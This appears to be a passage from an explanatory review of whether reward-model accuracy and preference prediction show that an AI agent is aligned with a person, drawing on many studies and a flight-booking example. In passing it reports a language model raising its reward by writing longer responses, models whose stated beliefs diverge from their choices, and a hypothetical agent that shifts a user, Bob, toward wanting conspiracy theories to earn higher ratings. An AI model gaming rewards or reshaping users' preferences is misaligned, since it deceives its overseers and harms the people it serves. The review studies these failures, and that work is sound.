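The ten reward models differed only in how many random labels their training data contained. Commercial reward models also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make, so accuracy may be less informative about them.

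#### Strong results for best-of-n sampling

Malik and colleagues provide the best evidence that a reward model's accuracy predicts how well it chooses among new options. They tested 113 reward models on RewardBench 2, then used each one to pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks, covering subjects such as math, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

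Theory supports this result. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible for best-of-n sampling, because only the order of the scores matters. The same is true of an agent choosing a flight from a list. However, the experiment chose among only 16 responses from one language model, so it doesn't test what happens with thousands of options, where rare large errors would matter most.

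#### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

In reinforcement learning, the size of the differences between scores matters as well as their order. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write a good response or a bad one. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 0.80 and 0.20. Both rank the good response higher, but the training method raises a response's probability according to how far its score is above average. That distance is 0.005 for the first reward model and 0.30 for the second, so the second pushes the language model toward the good response 60 times as strongly.

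Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the responses that the language model is likely to write. They prove that training is slow when reward variance is low, no matter how accurate the reward model is. The minimum training time they derive grows tenfold when the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. Because the variance depends on which responses are likely, the same reward model can work well for training one language model and badly for training another.

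They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a larger reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs, some written by the language model and the rest taken from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. All the scores were on the same overall scale.

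| Share of training pairs written by the language model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on responses in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Constructed from the true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the language model more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance. It correlated at −0.28 with accuracy measured on the language model's own responses, and at −0.51 with accuracy measured on the dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

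The negative correlations depend heavily on the constructed reward model. Among the other five, ranking by accuracy on the language model's own responses gives the same order as ranking by variance, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of variance. Ranking by accuracy on the dataset gives nearly the reverse order. A developer who tested only on the dataset would have preferred the reward model with no training on the language model's own responses, but Razin and colleagues found that this reward model worked poorly for training the language model.

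Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward leveled off sooner and could start to fall. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four publicly available reward models. Training with the least accurate one, which had the highest variance, raised that model's scores the most but didn't produce the largest gain in true reward.

#### Testing on the right responses

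Malik and colleagues also used PPO to train a language model with each of 17 of their reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Very inaccurate reward models gave poor results, but those with accuracies anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% all raised the average to about 60, so extra accuracy within that range made little difference.

Some of the most accurate reward models did much worse than this. They came from a different line of models than the language model they were used to train, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply the method behind a top-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the reward model as it is.

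*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement from training. Accuracy on examples from the training prompts was a considerably better guide to which reward model would work best. As with the new flight route, the benchmark tests the reward model on different prompts from the ones it will have to judge.

The evidence isn't entirely consistent. Wen and colleagues found no reliable benefit from testing on responses written by the language model they were optimizing. Their reward models all learned from the same responses, with different numbers of reversed labels, so none had a particular advantage in judging that model's writing. Some of the reward models in Razin and colleagues' study did have such an advantage.

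#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared two judges that write out their reasons before choosing between responses. The judges' accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. When the researchers used each judge to train the same language model, the scores the judge gave rose in both cases. The model trained with one judge kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but the performance of the model trained with the other collapsed.

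The judges differed in how often they were right for a bad reason, as with the bulleted list. On one benchmark, 59% of the harmful judge's correct choices came with a reason that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% of the other judge's. Lai and colleagues therefore propose a stricter score that counts a choice as correct only if the reason is also right. Across the judges they trained with, the language model's final performance had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with ordinary accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and 0.92 to 0.96 with the stricter score.

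Most of that contrast comes from the one collapse. Lai and colleagues list full results for the other six judges, and the correlations recalculated for those six alone are about 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still does better, but accuracy looks far more useful than it does in the published figures. However, a developer would most want to predict a collapse, and accuracy did not predict this one.

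The stricter score also has problems. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. A written reason also may not be the real basis for a choice, just as the flight models' stated beliefs often didn't match the flights they picked.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar failure with a simpler cause. Scores on RewardBench generally reflected the quality of a reward model, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better language model after training. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model increased its reward mainly by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response length stayed much more stable and the results were better.

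#### Robots and personal preferences

In simulated robot tasks, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between held-out accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning. It measured accuracy by the average size of the reward error, not by the share of correct choices. This measure penalizes a reward model for giving scores that are too close together, which may partly explain why the measure predicted training results so well.

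*Personalized RewardBench* is closest to the flight task, because its pairs differ mainly in whether a response suits a particular user. The paper tests whether six reward models' accuracy on these pairs predicts how well a small language model serves users' preferences when guided by each reward model. A larger language model judged the results using a list of what each user wanted. The rank correlation between accuracy and these judgments was 0.26 when the reward models picked the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when they were used for PPO training.

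Two sets of pairs from an earlier personalized benchmark had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. The paper concludes that accuracy on its own benchmark faithfully predicts a reward model's effect in practice, but the data don't support this. With only six reward models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper points out that each reward model's accuracy was measured precisely, on roughly 800 to 1,100 pairs per subject area. That makes the ranking of the six by accuracy more reliable, but it is little evidence of whether the same relationship would hold for other reward models. The reward models also judged the responses without any information about the user, so the experiment doesn't test whether a reward model that had learned one person's preferences would serve that person better.

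## Would a perfect score show that an agent is aligned with a person?

No, a perfect score would show only that the agent's estimate of the person's rewards identifies the options counted as right in the test. With real people, those are usually the options they chose, which may not be the ones they would be happiest with. The agent could also know what a person wants and do something else, or change what the person wants. The score also doesn't account for other people affected by the choice. These objections matter less for an agent that books flights than for one that helps run someone's life.

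*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the common meaning of alignment, which is that an AI system acts in accordance with people's preferences, values or intentions.

### Same choices, different preferences

Suppose a customer always books the cheapest flight and an agent predicts every booking. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that even perfect prediction would not show what a person wants. The paper explains behavior using a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into actions, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

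| What the customer wants | How the customer chooses | What the agent should book |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap flights | Takes the best flight | The cheapest |
| Expensive flights | Takes the worst flight | The most expensive |
| Nothing in particular | Books the cheapest out of habit | Any flight |

All three explanations predict the same booking from every list, so we can't tell them apart by observing more bookings. Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that any reward function fits any behavior, because some possible planner ignores the reward and produces exactly that behavior. If the agent assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its regret would be at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

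A held-out test avoids this problem by assuming that people choose what they like, so an agent that inferred that the person loves expensive flights would score zero. The original flight study didn't need this assumption to score its program, because the researchers had assigned the true weights.

More ordinary biases cause the same difficulty. Suppose a booking site shows prices in large type and stops in small type. A customer has true weights of −1 on price and −0.8 on stops, but tends to overlook the stops and chooses as if the weight on stops were −0.2. An agent that infers −1 and −0.2 will predict every booking the customer makes, but by the angle rule it will pick the worse flight for them in about 15% of pairs.

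Choosing the simplest explanation, for instance the one that takes the shortest computer program to describe, may not identify what the person wants, because wrong explanations can be simple too. Turning "wants cheap flights and chooses well" into "wants expensive flights and chooses badly" takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. The habit explanation is also short, since it only has to describe the behavior.

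A realistic explanation also has to describe people's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the realistic one is more complex, and support this with informal arguments.

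#### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. They must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set of them. One candidate is the Boltzmann rule, which rules out the possibility that the customer always picks the worst flight. But it treats mistakes as random, so it misses the effect of the small type.

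Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning they make good use of limited time and mental effort. Under this assumption, a planner that skims a list for prices is plausible because skimming saves effort. A planner that carefully finds the worst flight is implausible because this takes as much effort as finding the best one and gains nothing. The assumption also gives an agent a reason to trust choices more when the person thought about them for longer.

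Tan and colleagues say only that this approach may avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version of it that explains biases as efficient in the environments where humans evolved. They objected that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would wrongly treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection is weaker against an agent that assumes only that people have limited time.

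Some evidence suggests that better assumptions about how people choose improve the inferred reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists earlier studies in which modeling people's uncertainty or typical errors helped, but those studies assumed that a person's way of choosing stays fixed over time.

#### Detecting a bias by intervening

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when an agent could detect a bias. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options and learns from experience how often each one turns out well. The agent sees the choices but not the outcomes.

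They first consider a fixed bias, where the user experiences a good outcome as good with probability u and a bad outcome as good with probability v:

apparent success rate = u × true success rate + v × (1 − true success rate)

Suppose an airline gives a customer a good trip 40% of the time, and the customer remembers all the good trips correctly but half of the bad ones as good. To the customer, the success rate appears to be 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. An unbiased customer of an airline with 70% good trips would behave exactly the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the choices can tell the two customers apart better than by guessing.

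This bias makes every airline look better without changing which one looks best, as long as u is larger than v. If v is larger, the order reverses and the customer comes to favor the airline with the worst trips, like the customer in the table who takes the worst flight.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against one's beliefs, is easier to detect if the agent can intervene. The agent makes the user's favorite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user loses confidence in it, while a biased user reinterprets the failures and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user starts out confident enough in the option, enough failures distinguish the two types of user as reliably as desired. The same test can fail for a fixed bias, and nobody has shown whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

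A booking agent can't reasonably ruin a customer's trips to learn what the customer prefers, but it could show the stops in large type for a while. If the customer starts avoiding stops, the small type may have been hiding a real preference, although large type could also make stops seem more important than they are.

### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

A program that scores every flight and picks the one with the highest score always acts on its inferred reward. Other agents may not act on theirs, as with the language models that recommended different flights from the ones their stated beliefs implied. To certify such an agent, a tester has to examine its behavior.

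In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) try to design the shortest possible test of alignment, which they compare to a driver's test. They count an agent as aligned if, from every situation, its behavior earns a true reward within some tolerance of the maximum possible. For exact alignment, the tolerance is zero.

Their main theorem says that a short test can prove exact alignment under these conditions:

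- The tester knows the true reward.
- The agent is rational, meaning that it always takes the best action under some reward function.
- That reward function is linear in features that the tester also knows.
- The tester can ask for the agent's weights, for its rewards or expected future rewards in particular situations, or for its preferences between two courses of action.

A small version of the flight task shows why the test can be so short. Suppose prices and stops can each be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives nine flights and 36 pairs. The customer's weights are −1 on price and −0.4 on stops. Two questions are enough:

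1. Two flights cost the same, and one has fewer stops. The agent should prefer the one with fewer stops, which shows that its weight on stops is negative.
2. One flight is cheaper by 0.5, and the other has fewer stops by 1. The agent should prefer the cheaper one, which shows that its weight on price is negative and more than twice as large as its weight on stops.

Any weights that pass both questions rank all 36 pairs correctly, so the other 34 questions are unnecessary. Brown and colleagues likewise list every comparison that an aligned agent must get right and remove those that follow from the rest. For one simulated robot crossing an island, this left two questions.

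A driving-simulator experiment covered the harder case where the tester can't write down the true reward. A program asked a simulated person to compare pairs of maneuvers, then built a test from the answers. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them used only six of the original 100 questions. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's answers was 72% accurate.

Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester can certify approximate alignment with two queries, in every environment with the same situations and the same true reward. For each query, the tester has to design a test environment and see everything the agent would do in it, which is far more than one choice.

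#### When the agent may not maximize a reward

The two flight questions can stand in for the other 34 pairs only because the test assumes a rational agent with linear weights, whose choices must be consistent. An agent that follows no single reward could answer both questions correctly and still choose badly on other pairs. The test also assumes that an agent acts on the preferences it reports, and language models may not satisfy either assumption.

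Brown and colleagues prove that, without the rationality assumption, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because the agent might behave randomly and happen to choose well during the test. For example, an agent that errs once in every 1,000 choices on average has a 37% chance of getting 1,000 in a row right.

The requirement for shared features is less strict than it sounds. Brown and colleagues point out that a neural network can learn the features, and that some robots can detect when their features don't explain a person's behavior and ask for help. They leave relaxing the rationality assumption to future work.

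An agent can be unpredictable in new conditions even when its goal is known and it pursues that goal competently. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works on its usual patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. The table shows the success rates it might expect under two causal models of the disease.

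| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything observed about the usual patients, but they lead to different treatments for the new ones. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behavior which model it uses. Bellot and colleagues also derive when past behavior does rule out some actions, which is more likely if the new conditions were already common in the old data.

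In the flight task, the agent knows every feature of every flight. A real travel assistant has to predict some of them, such as the chance of missing a connection, so it could have the right reward weights and still choose a bad flight on a new route.

### Are preferences the right target?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is a leading advocate of building machines that learn what people prefer and act to satisfy it. Tan and colleagues call such approaches "preferentist" and argue that preferences are too limited a goal. They acknowledge that supporters, including Russell, recognize many of the difficulties, such as preferences that are antisocial or that change.

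One of their objections is that people sometimes have no preference to learn. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a rich country without political freedom may be unable to say which is better, yet not regard the two as equal. If the options were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one country would decide the choice, but it often wouldn't. A single reward for each option can't represent this, because one reward must be higher or the two must tie. A held-out test can't represent it either, because it counts one of the options as correct. Researchers can instead give each option several scores or a range, which allows an agent to recognize that a choice is hard.

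Tan and colleagues also argue that preferences come from deeper reasons and values, and that an agent must understand these to predict what a person would endorse in a new situation. A customer may choose nonstop flights to get home to their children sooner. A weight on the number of stops doesn't capture this reason, which also matters when the customer chooses a job.

Tan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of maximizing a user's preferences. It should admit when it is unsure what the user wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and put the user's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict. Developers could train it on people's judgments of what good assistance looks like. Society would still have to agree on those standards, and Tan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive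 list.

The two sides disagree less about tasks like booking flights. Tan and colleagues say that a single reward function can be appropriate for travel planning, because people are usually willing to trade time against comfort. They add that a good assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. Held-out accuracy could therefore measure one of the skills such an assistant needs.

### Preferences that change

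*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An inferred reward could match either request perfectly, but that wouldn't settle which one the assistant should follow.

The problem is worse when the agent causes the change. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. He rates the first one at −100 and each later one at +100. An agent that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives over time will show him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead. The agent could then get a perfect score on a held-out test of Bob's later choices, since it would know exactly what he now wants. *Constructive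 Alignment* makes the general point that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether an agent respected what they want or shaped it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count when the same person changes over time. The table shows five of them.

| Preferences used to judge the agent's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the agent for making the person easier to satisfy |
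| Those the person ends up with | Ignores any earlier objections to the influence |
| Those the person started with | Can keep the person from changing their mind |
| Those the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping the person improve on that course |
| All those the person could come to have, which must each favor the agent's help over no help | May allow the agent to do nothing at all |

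Keeping to the original preferences doesn't prevent unwanted influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate being one. An agent that followed his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one after he came to hate it.

Updating the estimate regularly helps if the person is free to change. But Bob would confirm that he wants more conspiracy theories. We also can't tell from the ratings whether an influence is legitimate, because a student who dislikes a subject at first and later values having learned it could give the same ratings.

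When people change their minds because they have learned something, an agent can try to infer what they would want if they were better informed. Tan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, because some changes of mind don't make a person better informed. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct answer. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without one.

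### Other people's interests

A customer's true reward may leave out other people affected by the choice. An employee might want the most comfortable flight at the company's expense, and an agent with perfect held-out accuracy would book it. If a person cares about others, as a parent cares about a child, an agent can learn that as part of the person's reward, but it then considers the child's interests only as far as the parent does.

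A traditional solution is to combine everyone's rewards. Tan and colleagues describe a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which assumes that each person and the AI system maximize expected reward and that everyone has the same beliefs about what will happen. If the system must also prefer any option that everyone prefers, its reward has to be a weighted sum:

combined reward = w₁ × reward of person 1 + w₂ × reward of person 2 + …

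Held-out accuracy doesn't help choose these weights. Suppose two colleagues have to travel together. One prefers flight X by 0.2 and the other prefers flight Y by 0.3, so an agent that weights the two colleagues equally books Y. If the agent had inferred reward weights twice as large for the first colleague, it would still predict all of that person's choices, but their preference for X would become 0.4 and the agent would book X.

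Some people's claims may also deserve more weight than they would get from adding up everyone's preferences. Tan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy an AI system that can generate copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but one could still argue that copyright holders should have a veto. In other cases, developers might give more weight to the people a decision could harm most, who often know more about the harm. A good assistant would also refuse some requests, such as a direct request to harm someone, even if it had correctly inferred that the user wanted this.
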